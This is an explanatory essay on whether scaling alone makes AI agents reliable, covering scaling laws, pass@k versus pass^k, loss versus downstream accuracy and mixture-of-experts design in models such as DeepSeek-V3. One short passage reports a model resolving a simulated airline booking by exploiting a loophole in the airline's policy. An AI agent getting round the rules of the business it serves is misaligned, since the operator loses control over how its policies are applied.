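# Will larger models alone make reliable AI agents? The arguments and the evidence from mixture-of-experts models

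## What does it mean to make a model bigger, and to call an agent reliable?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps. It reads a request, uses other software to look things up or change them, and responds to the results. Scaling means improving the language model by making it larger and training it on more text with more computation. People disagree about whether scaling will produce reliable agents. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz made a technical argument for the sceptical view. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was eight models combined in a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model to process each piece of text. He also said that a laboratory does this when it has run out of ideas.

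Suppose an airline's agent books, changes and refunds tickets, and handles 90% of requests correctly. Out of a thousand customers a day, a hundred get the wrong seat, the wrong amount or an unjustified refusal. Whether a model ten times larger would make this agent dependable depends partly on the job. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may still be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work before it takes effect. The same agent issuing refunds unsupervised is, in their words, "an unacceptable autonomous system". The answer also depends on what "larger" means, which requires defining some terms.

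### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might handle "refundable" as "refund" and "able". The model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations arranged in *layers*. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before it. In a network for images, the first layers may detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into objects or faces (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

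*Parameters* are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between one layer and the next. A layer that takes in 1,000 numbers, puts out 1,000, and connects every input to every output has a million weights. Engineers enlarge a model by widening its layers or adding more of them, and people usually mean the parameter count when they talk about a model's size.

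Training consists mostly of predicting the next token in existing text. The *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69. At 10% the loss is 2.30, and at 100% it is zero. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. That average covers all kinds of text, from recipes to court rulings, while whether a refund is correct depends on only a few tokens. A lower loss is therefore a good sign about the model in general, but only weak evidence about how well it will do any particular job.

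*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. A common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training text. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a guess, and in about four more operations when the algorithm works out how to correct it. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations. The formula counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token, which in a mixture of experts are a fraction of those it stores.

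### From model to agent

A language model only produces text. To refund an airline ticket, it needs a *scaffold*, or harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs its steps. The model writes a request to look up a reservation, and the scaffold runs the query on the airline's database and returns the result. The model then reads the fare rules, asks the customer to confirm, and writes a refund command, which the scaffold carries out. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stresses that testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together. It also distinguishes what an agent writes from the result it produces. An agent may end a conversation with "Your flight has been booked", but the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

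Even that test can give the wrong result. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 dealt with a simulated booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader marked the attempt as a failure, although the outcome was better for the customer than the expected solution. A real airline might have been less pleased with it than the customer.

Developers can also use computation on an agent in two ways that don't require more parameters. One is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A simulated airline can supply the reward automatically, giving one point if the database ends up with the right refund and none otherwise. *MUA-RL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to agents that use tools in conversation with a user, and tested them on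 retail and airline customer service.

*Inference-time reasoning* leaves the parameters unchanged. The model uses more tokens on each request because it writes out intermediate steps before it acts, for instance that the fare is non-refundable, that the airline cancelled the flight, and that the cancellation rule therefore overrides the fare rule. In 2025 Anthropic tested a "think" tool, an extra action that let Claude 3.7 Sonnet stop and reason in the middle of a task, on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which a second model plays the customer. Success on the airline tasks rose from 37% to 57% when the tool was combined with a prompt full of examples of how to reason about requests. Without the examples, the tool scored lower, at about the level of the model's built-in reasoning mode, so much of the gain came from better instructions. On the easier retail tasks,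 the tool alone raised success only from 78.3% to 81.2%.

More reasoning does not always raise an agent's score. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested a range of models on the same airline tasks in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4 completed 44% of them both with and without its high reasoning setting. OpenAI's small model o4-mini scored 22% on low and 18% on high, a difference of two tasks out of 50. But the low and high settings cost almost the same to run, which suggests that the higher setting added little reasoning, so these runs are a poor test of whether more reasoning helps.

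The choice of model mattered far more on that leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and DeepSeek R1 scored 10%. None of these percentages is a fair estimate of the share of real customers an agent would serve correctly. Rabanser and colleagues note that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When they kept only the 26 tasks without errors, accuracy rose markedly across the models they tested.

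### Three readings of "scaling alone"

With these terms in hand, "a model ten times larger" turns out to describe at least three different projects.

Under the narrowest reading, *more parameters only*, engineers multiply the parameter count by ten and keep the training text and method the same. Training compute also goes up tenfold. The network can store more patterns but has no new text to learn them from. If the text contains few worked examples of airline refunds, the larger model learns from the same few examples.

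In a second sense, making a model bigger means increasing its parameters and training data together. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times the compute. The larger model also sees more examples of nearly everything, including people applying rules to awkward cases. Laboratories did roughly this for years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came largely from making models larger and using more data and computing power in the initial training.

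The broadest reading of "bigger" includes *compute of every kind*: larger models, more training text, longer reinforcement learning and more reasoning on each request. Under this reading, the airline could keep its model the same size but train it on a million simulated refunds and have it check the fare rules twice before paying out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, finds that improvements since January 2025 have increasingly come from training after the initial stage and from extra computation when the model is used, "rather than from increasing model size alone".

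People who argue about scaling often mean different things by the word. One person says that scaling has stalled, meaning that adding parameters alone now brings little improvement. Another says that scaling works, and points to a model that improved through reinforcement learning. Both could be right, and both could cite the same report.

Clear definitions don't settle the whole disagreement, because part of it is about evidence. Researchers had to work out suitable tasks, rewards and training methods before using more computation for reinforcement learning could produce better agents. A sceptic can fairly ask whether a programme that depends on such inventions is still scaling *alone*. A defender can reply that the inventions are modest and that most of the improvement comes from the computation.

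### Capability and reliability

An agent has the *capability* to do a task if it can do it at all. Its *reliability* is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it performs. For the airline, reliability depends on whether the agent gets the refund right every time and, when it doesn't, whether the failure is harmless. A success rate counts all failures equally, whether the agent is unsure of a fare rule and passes the customer to a human clerk, which takes a few more minutes, or pays the wrong person, which somebody must then undo.

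Rabanser and colleagues give an example similar to the airline's. An agent receives a customer's refund request five times, identically worded and under the same policy, and approves it three times and refuses it twice. The agent can give the right answer, whichever that is, but it may treat two customers in the same position differently, and the company may face a legal claim as a result.

Two measures make the contrast exact. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed. With a single attempt they are the same number. Suppose that an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts at a task, and that the attempts are independent of one another. Then for five attempts

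pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997, or 99.97%

pass^5 = 0.8⁵ = 0.328, or about 33%.

Both lines describe the same agent on the same task. By the first figure, the agent can almost always do the job, but by the second, it gets through five identical requests without a mistake only a third of the time. Which figure matters depends on whether someone can discard the failed attempts. A programmer can generate five versions of a function, run the tests and keep the one that works, but an airline cannot issue five refunds and keep the correct one. For the agent that is right nine times in ten, pass^5 is 59%.

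The calculation assumes that an agent is equally likely to succeed at every task, which isn't true of real agents. Suppose two agents both average 80%. The first has an 80% chance of success on each task, so it gets the scores just given, 99.97% and 33%. The second always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest. It scores 80% on both measures, because repeating a task never changes the result. The airline would much rather have the second agent, because it can find out which requests the agent gets wrong and send those to a clerk.

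The benchmark *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures this difference by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate. The result is 0.512 / 0.8 = 0.64 for the agent with an 80% chance on every task, and 1 for the agent with fixed strengths and weaknesses. This ratio has to be read alongside the success rate, because an agent that always completes the same one task in ten and fails the rest also scores 1.

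Estimating these quantities from a limited number of trials has a trap in it. Testers do not know an agent's true success rate; they run n trials of a task and count c successes. The obvious shortcut is to put c/n into the formulas above. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) demonstrates that for pass@k this gives answers that are consistently too low. The remedy is to ask what would happen if one drew k of the n recorded trials at random. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

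pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and, by the same reasoning,

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

For pass^k, the shortcut errs in the other direction, giving estimates that are too high on average. With eight successes in ten trials, it gives 33%. The counting method gives 22%, because only 56 of the 252 possible sets of five trials contain no failure. Over many tasks, the counting method is right on average.

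One objection is that all this becomes unnecessary once models are good enough, because an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. The reply is stronger for AI in general than for the airline, whose refund rules don't get harder when researchers publish a new benchmark. On a fixed job, a rising success rate also raises pass^k. But for five correct refunds in a row to be 99% likely, with the same chance each time, the agent must succeed on 99.8% of attempts, so its failure rate would have to fall from one in ten to one in five hundred.

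## How much can a model gain from size if nothing else changes?

A larger model's loss is much easier to predict than its failure rate as an airline agent, for which nobody has a formula. Since 2020, researchers have predicted loss with *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to many training runs that relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text. These formulas also imply a limit on how far size alone can reduce loss.

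### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls as a power law: each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, as long as the model has plenty of text. They advised a laboratory with ten times more compute to use most of it on size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. But they warned that returns diminish if either model size or the amount of text stays fixed while the other grows. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text to avoid this.

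Laboratories followed the advice about size. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and the largest dense model of the time, MT-NLG, had 530 billion. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.) All three learned from roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were too large for the amount of training they received. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment training makes at each step and normally falls over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of length. Losses measured partway through a run were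 therefore higher than those from a short run with a schedule to match, which biased the comparison in favour of size. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, a model four times larger. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, though Chinchilla did worse in four subjects, including formal logic. Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm, which may explain some of the difference.

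The result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the guidance and found that it holds up. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule applies only to getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers now train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

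### Why size alone runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure of the next word after "the passenger's name is", for example. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

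Now hold D fixed and let N grow. The size penalty shrinks towards zero, but the other two terms don't contain N and stay where they are. Even an infinitely large model is left with a loss of

E + B/D^β.

The numbers need some care, because the constants in the original paper were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants worse. Their own fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, and it agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with GPT-3's size and amount of text, the formula then gives these losses:

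| Change | Predicted loss | Improvement | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 2.009 | – | 1× |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.976 | 0.033 | 10× |
| Unlimited parameters | 1.949 | 0.059 | unlimited |
| Ten times the tokens | 1.933 | 0.075 | 10× |
| Ten times both | 1.901 | 0.108 | 100× |

Training on ten times as much text lowers the loss more than making the model infinitely large. A loss of 2.009 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of 13.4%, on a geometric average. Unlimited size raises that to 14.2%. The ranking is the same with the original, unrounded constants as with the refit. With the original constants, unlimited size lowers the loss by 0.062 and ten times the text lowers it by 0.106.

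The gain from size depends on how much text the model has had for its size. GPT-3 was short of text, with fewer than two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 20, and for such a model the formula predicts almost equal gains from ten times the parameters (0.045) and ten times the text (0.043). Size alone can therefore be a reasonable next step for a model that has had plenty of text. Each further tenfold increase in size helps less, because it removes about 55% of the remaining size penalty.

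These figures extrapolate well beyond the experiments, whose largest models had about 16 billion parameters. The formula may also combine size and text in the wrong way. It adds a separate penalty for each, and *Skaling* (2026) reports that a law that couples them usually extrapolates better. On one large grid of training runs, the coupled law's error for larger models was about a third as big. A different formula would change the numbers in the table but would not necessarily remove the limit. Kaplan and colleagues' formula also couples size and text, and with the text held fixed it still levels off at a loss that depends only on D.

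### Why a lower loss may not mean a better agent

Loss is an average over tokens, but an agent can fail because of a single one. Suppose a conversation about a refund runs to 1,000 tokens, and the outcome depends on whether the agent writes "approve" or "refuse". If a new model lowers the probability of the correct word from 90% to 10%, its loss on that token rises by 2.2, but its average loss over the conversation rises by only 0.0022. The tenfold larger model in the table improved its average loss by fifteen times that amount, so it could handle this refund much worse than the smaller model and still predict text clearly better overall.

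A small drop in loss can also accompany a large gain in ability. According to the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss should be only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. So the 0.033 drop in loss that a GPT-3-sized model would get from ten times the parameters might be useful. But it would require ten times the compute, while Chinchilla improved on Gopher with no extra compute.

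Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how much useful information the averaging loses. They trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks from the first fifth of its training run. When the network received the probabilities of individual tokens, its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual method of fitting a curve to average loss. Most of that improvement came from using the earlier accuracies as input. Adding token probabilities improved the forecasts further, but adding average loss did not. A version of the network with no information about loss did better than one with average loss on eight of the ten benchmarks that the paper lists separately.

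### The argument that larger models would disappoint

In 2021, when GPT-3 was the model to beat, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the case for expecting great things from scaling and then disputed part of it. The case has four steps:

1. More compute and more text will keep lowering the loss, without new ideas.
2. The loss may go on falling until only the true unpredictability of text remains.
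3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities, since the text includes textbooks, translations and arguments between economists.
4. Models gain ability fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

nost accepted everything except the last step. The most valuable abilities might depend on the final sliver of loss, which no affordable amount of compute would reach. (The argument assumes that text grows along with compute. If only the parameters grow, the formula above already contradicts the first step.)

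In this view, scaling mostly "de-noises" abilities that small models already have. The evidence was that BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, roughly matched it on most of a set of language tests. Researchers had trained BERT-Large on examples of each task, while GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt. A larger model might therefore score higher partly because it was better at identifying which task the tester wanted. nost also thought that larger models went longer between mistakes but that the mistakes stayed just as senseless. In one sample, GPT-3 reproduced an encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film, switched to an invented plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive, and ended with a film review.

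Unpredictable failures are harder for an airline to handle than predictable ones, because it can't send the requests that will fail to a clerk in advance. Most thought that language models' failures were mostly unpredictable, and that scaling made them less frequent but no easier to foresee.

A fellow blogger, janus, replied in the comments that removing noise may be exactly what a long task needs. If a model picks an acceptable token 90% of the time, it gets through a 100-token task without a fatal error about three times in 100,000. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Steady gains in per-token accuracy could therefore make an unusable system usable quite suddenly. nost answered that ordinary writing also takes many steps, and its quality had improved smoothly, partly because a slightly odd word doesn't ruin a text. The change is sudden only when a single error can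 ruin the task and the model's accuracy is passing through the critical range. Errors do more harm in refunds than in prose, so janus's argument is stronger for the airline than for the Harry Potter plot.

By the time the post appeared, its author no longer agreed with all of it. A note added in November 2021 mentioned early results from a large collection of tests, in which some abilities had improved sharply at around 100 billion parameters.

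### Predicting ability from compute

Researchers can measure whether abilities keep rising as loss falls. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained using different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Their average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against loss. According to earlier work reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss tracks ability provided the training data stay the same.

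Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute. The team, at Apple, carried out 130 training runs with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Writing Q for accuracy and C for training compute, they fitted

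−log Q = A/C^α

to each benchmark separately, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. They used the cheaper runs for the fit and then predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The best was for a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and the worst was for school mathematics problems, at 5.6.

There is good evidence that ability rises as loss falls, at least for short questions with a known answer. But an error of two percentage points is large for the airline, because an agent that fails once in fifty requests and one that fails once in five hundred differ by only 1.8 points.

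Krajewski and colleagues also separated size from text, using the same form as the Chinchilla formula but without the term E:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

Its average error was 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit. Increasing size can improve accuracy only up to a limit, as with loss, because when the text is fixed, the second term remains however large the model becomes. If that term were 0.2, no number of parameters could raise accuracy above 82%.

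In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On others, performance jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse or showed no trend. Details of the set-up also mattered, since one test of common sense had an irregular pattern in one study and a regular one in another. Some of the irregularity comes from measurement, because a trend is hard to see when all the models have similar losses.

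The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies selected tasks differently. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular benchmarks and, when fitting their curves for the larger models, left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, where results are noisiest. Lourie and colleagues did not select among the tasks. Together, the findings suggest that many abilities follow a predictable curve, but that somebody has to check each one. An airline would have to test several models on refund decisions before assuming that performance on them follows such a curve.

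Laboratories train a model further after it has learned to predict text and before they deploy it, and a lower loss before this further training doesn't guarantee a better result after it. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that had the same size and amount of training text but differed in one training setting. Those with lower loss usually did better at reasoning tasks after further training, but in three of the five groups some did worse. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found a more regular pattern on chess puzzles. At any given size, the stronger starting model was consistently stronger after further training on worked examples.

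*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks at finished models instead. It uses scores for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate, for each amount of initial training compute, the score that only the top 2% exceeded. On four of six benchmarks this score barely changed over time, so compute was a good guide to what a developer could reach. In difficult mathematics it kept rising, so later developers got more from the same compute. nost had expected larger models to improve little at abstract reasoning, and the progress in mathematics came at least partly from something other than scale.

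Zhang and colleagues also compared the boundary with the scores of models that had only learned to predict text. Those models were already close to it on tests of knowledge, but they were far below it in mathematics and in following instructions, which is most of what applying a fare policy involves.

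## How does a mixture-of-experts model work?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can grow with much less of the usual increase in computation. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) treats this as a separate way to scale, in which the parameter count grows while the computation per token stays constant. This is scaling in the narrowest sense, where only the number of parameters increases.

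### One token's path through a layer

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, networks in which each layer has two parts. Suppose a model is reading "The airline refunded the charge" and has reached the last word. The model represents this token as a list of several thousand numbers. The first part of the layer, *attention*, compares that list with the lists for the earlier tokens and adds in information from the relevant ones. The list for "charge" can then reflect that the word means a fee the airline refunded, not an electrical charge.

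The second part, the *feed-forward block*, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list by large grids of weights, with a simple non-linear step in between, and produces a new list of the same length. The layer adds this to the list it started from and passes the sum to the next layer.

An MoE layer keeps the attention part and replaces the single feed-forward block with several blocks side by side, the *experts*. Each expert has its own weights, and a small trained component, the *router*, picks k of them for each token. (This k has nothing to do with the k in pass@k.) Write x for the token's list of numbers, n for the number of experts and F_i(x) for the output of expert i. The router first multiplies x by its own weights, W, to get one score for each expert:

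h = W · x

A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(h_i) / (e^(h_1) + e^(h_2) + … + e^(h_n))

The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest p_i and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its p_i:

y = sum of p_i × F_i(x) over the chosen experts.

Take a layer with four experts and k = 2, and suppose the router gives "charge" these scores:

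| Expert | Router score | p_i | Runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.224 | yes |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.030 | no |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.609 | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.136 | no |

If the first number in expert 3's output is 10 and the first number in expert 1's is 2, the first number in the layer's output is 0.609 × 10 + 0.224 × 2 = 6.5. The layer doesn't run experts 2 and 4 for this token. The next layer has its own experts and its own router, which chooses among them.

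The two weights in the example add up to only 0.83. Many models rescale them to add up to 1, which here gives weights of 0.731 and 0.269 and an output of 7.8. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) got the same effect by discarding the scores of the unselected experts before applying softmax.

The router learns which expert suits which token without being given labels. The model multiplies each expert's output by the weight the router assigns it, so the training algorithm can calculate whether giving an expert slightly more weight would have lowered the loss, and it adjusts the router accordingly. It trains the experts at the same time.

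### Storage and computation in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers (DeepSeek, 2024). The first three have ordinary feed-forward blocks, and the other 58 are MoE layers. Each MoE layer has 256 routed experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, and one *shared expert* that processes every token.

An expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, or about 44 million parameters. From that one can work out where the model's parameters are:

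| | Stored | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in one MoE layer | 257 | 9 |
| Parameters in those experts | 11.3 billion | 0.4 billion |
| Parameters in the experts of all 58 layers | 656 billion | 23 billion |
| Everything else, including attention | 15 billion | 14 billion |
| Whole model | 671 billion | 37 billion |

DeepSeek-V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token. Its experts contain almost all of its parameters, but less than two-thirds of those it uses for a token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek employees, puts the training computation at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for a dense model with 405 billion parameters.

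### Spreading the work

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that this imbalance reinforces itself. An expert that happens to do slightly better early on receives more tokens, so it trains faster and then receives even more. The other experts hardly train, and the memory they occupy is wasted. The imbalance also slows computation, because engineers put the experts on different chips and the whole layer has to wait for the busiest one.

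One remedy is an *auxiliary loss*, a penalty for imbalance that the developers add to the ordinary training loss. Fedus and colleagues used

penalty = α × n × (f_1 P_1 + f_2 P_2 + … + f_n P_n),

where f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and a perfectly even load, every f and P is 0.25, and the penalty is α × 1. If the router sends every token to a single expert with complete confidence, the penalty is α × 4. They set α to 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main training. A much larger α would have a cost, since it would push tokens away from the experts that predict them best.

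Fedus and colleagues also capped the number of tokens that each expert could process at once:

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor.

For a batch of 800 tokens, four experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can take at most 250 tokens. If the router picks one expert per token and sends 300 tokens to expert 3, 50 of them don't fit. The model *drops* these tokens, meaning that they skip the expert and go on to the next layer. Whether a token is dropped can depend on the other tokens in the batch. A higher cap reduces dropping but wastes memory and computation on unused places. In these experiments the model typically dropped fewer than 1% of tokens.

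DeepSeek relied mainly on a third method, which gives each expert a *bias*. The router adds this number to the expert's score when it picks the top eight, but leaves it out when it weights their outputs. After each training step, the training software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. DeepSeek-V3 also replaces softmax with the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In the example above, expert 1 would get 0.731 and expert 4 0.622. If expert 1 stayed overloaded, expert 4 stayed underused and nothing else changed, the gap would close by 0.002 at each step, and after 55 steps the router would send "charge" to experts 3 and 4. DeepSeek also kept a very weak auxiliary loss, and reports that the model dropped no tokens in training and drops none in use.

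In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the auxiliary losses with the bias method raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 74.5% and on a programming test from 40.2% to 46.3%. The score on MMLU fell slightly, from 68.3% to 67.2%. The gains may come from balancing the load over a whole batch of texts, as the bias method does, rather than from the bias itself. The older penalty could require balance within each text. When DeepSeek trained smaller models with a penalty over the whole batch, their loss was 2.253, the same as with the bias method, compared with 2.258 for the penalty within each text. The stricter rule might do harm because it makes the router spread the tokens of a text entirely about mathematics over all the experts, even if a few of them suit mathematics best.

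Developers can also have the layer choose tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token. The online primer *Mixture of Experts* describes this method, known as *expert-choice routing*. The layer gives each expert a fixed number of tokens, choosing those that score highest for it. Every expert then has the same load, but different tokens may get different numbers of experts.

### What the design saves

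A mixture-of-experts model saves computation but not memory. All of its experts have to be in memory, because the next token may require any of them. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would do roughly the same amount of computation per token and take up 37 gigabytes.

DeepSeek runs the model for its customers on groups of at least 32 chips for reading a prompt and at least 320 for writing the answer. In the larger groups, each chip holds one expert from each layer, and 64 of the chips hold the shared expert and extra copies of the most used experts. These groups serve many users at once. For a single user, a server costing about $10,000 can run the complete model at nearly 20 tokens a second, according to Zhao and colleagues.

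Spreading experts over many chips also creates traffic between them. A token's list of numbers has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to travel back. During DeepSeek-V3's training, this took about as long as the computation itself. DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of the delay by transferring data while the chips were computing, and they restricted each token to experts on at most four machines.

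Zhao and colleagues estimate the limit that this traffic puts on the speed of writing. They assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, and that about 7,000 numbers per token travel to nine experts, at one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second, this takes

(1 + 2) × 32 × 9 × 7,000 bytes / 50 gigabytes per second = 121 microseconds.

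Alternating between two batches keeps the chips busy but doubles the time per layer. Over 61 layers, that comes to 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens a second. An airline's agent that reasoned for 2,000 tokens before approving a refund would keep the customer waiting for at least half a minute. With connections 18 times faster, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200 tokens a second, though nobody had tested that figure when it was published.

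### From whole models to small blocks

The mixture-of-experts idea is older than the transformer. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* in 1991. The survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) explains that classical mixtures divide the possible inputs into regions and use a different local model for each. According to Shazeer and colleagues, most later work kept this design, with the mixture as the whole model. In the standard version, every expert ran on every input, so the design saved no computation.

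Shazeer and colleagues instead placed an MoE layer inside a larger, pre-transformer language model and let the router choose experts again at every position in the text. Their largest low-computation version had 4,096 experts and ran four at a time. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, was 24% lower than that of models that used about the same computation, which means its loss was 0.27 lower.

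Earlier researchers thought a router needed to run at least two experts per token to have something to compare. Fedus and colleagues, who applied mixture-of-experts to transformers with up to a trillion parameters, found that one was enough. On the same hardware, their best version with one expert per token reached a set level of quality in 63 hours, while the best version with two took 69.

Later designs went back to running several experts but made each one smaller. Splitting each of the example's four experts in half and running four halves instead of two whole experts takes the same computation, but it gives the router 70 possible combinations of experts instead of 6. DeepSeek-V3 takes this much further, with 256 small experts. The shared expert is meant to learn what is useful for every token, such as general syntax, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

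### Experts are not separate chatbots

An expert in an MoE language model is one feed-forward block in one layer. It has no attention of its own, so it can't relate one word to another, and it can't write text. For each token, DeepSeek-V3's routers select 8 experts in each of 58 layers, which makes 464 selections. Each layer adds up the results before the next layer starts, and the other experts don't run for that token. Hotz's description of GPT-4 as eight models suggests eight chatbots that each draft an answer and then vote, but experts don't produce separate answers. An airline that wants several opinions on a refund has to run the whole model several times.

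### They seldom divide the work by subject

The French company Mistral studied its model Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer, and found no obvious connection between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it. Mixtral does not appear to have one expert for medicine and another for law, as the name "mixture of experts" suggests.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the test on a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer and runs four of them for each token. They fed it about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal texts and computer code. For each expert, they divided the share of its tokens that came from a source by that source's share of all the tokens. If experts specialized by source, most of these ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high. Most were close to 1, but a few experts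 received far more than their share of code or scientific papers.

A source is only a rough stand-in for a subject, so the researchers also looked at which features of the text led to each expert being selected. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into recognisable features, such as mentions of spices. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and sorted them by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, while random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3 groups in the deepest layer they tested and 10.8 in OLMoE, an open research model with 64 experts per layer. The experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but closer to chance than to a single subject. One expert, for example, responded both to instructions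 in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

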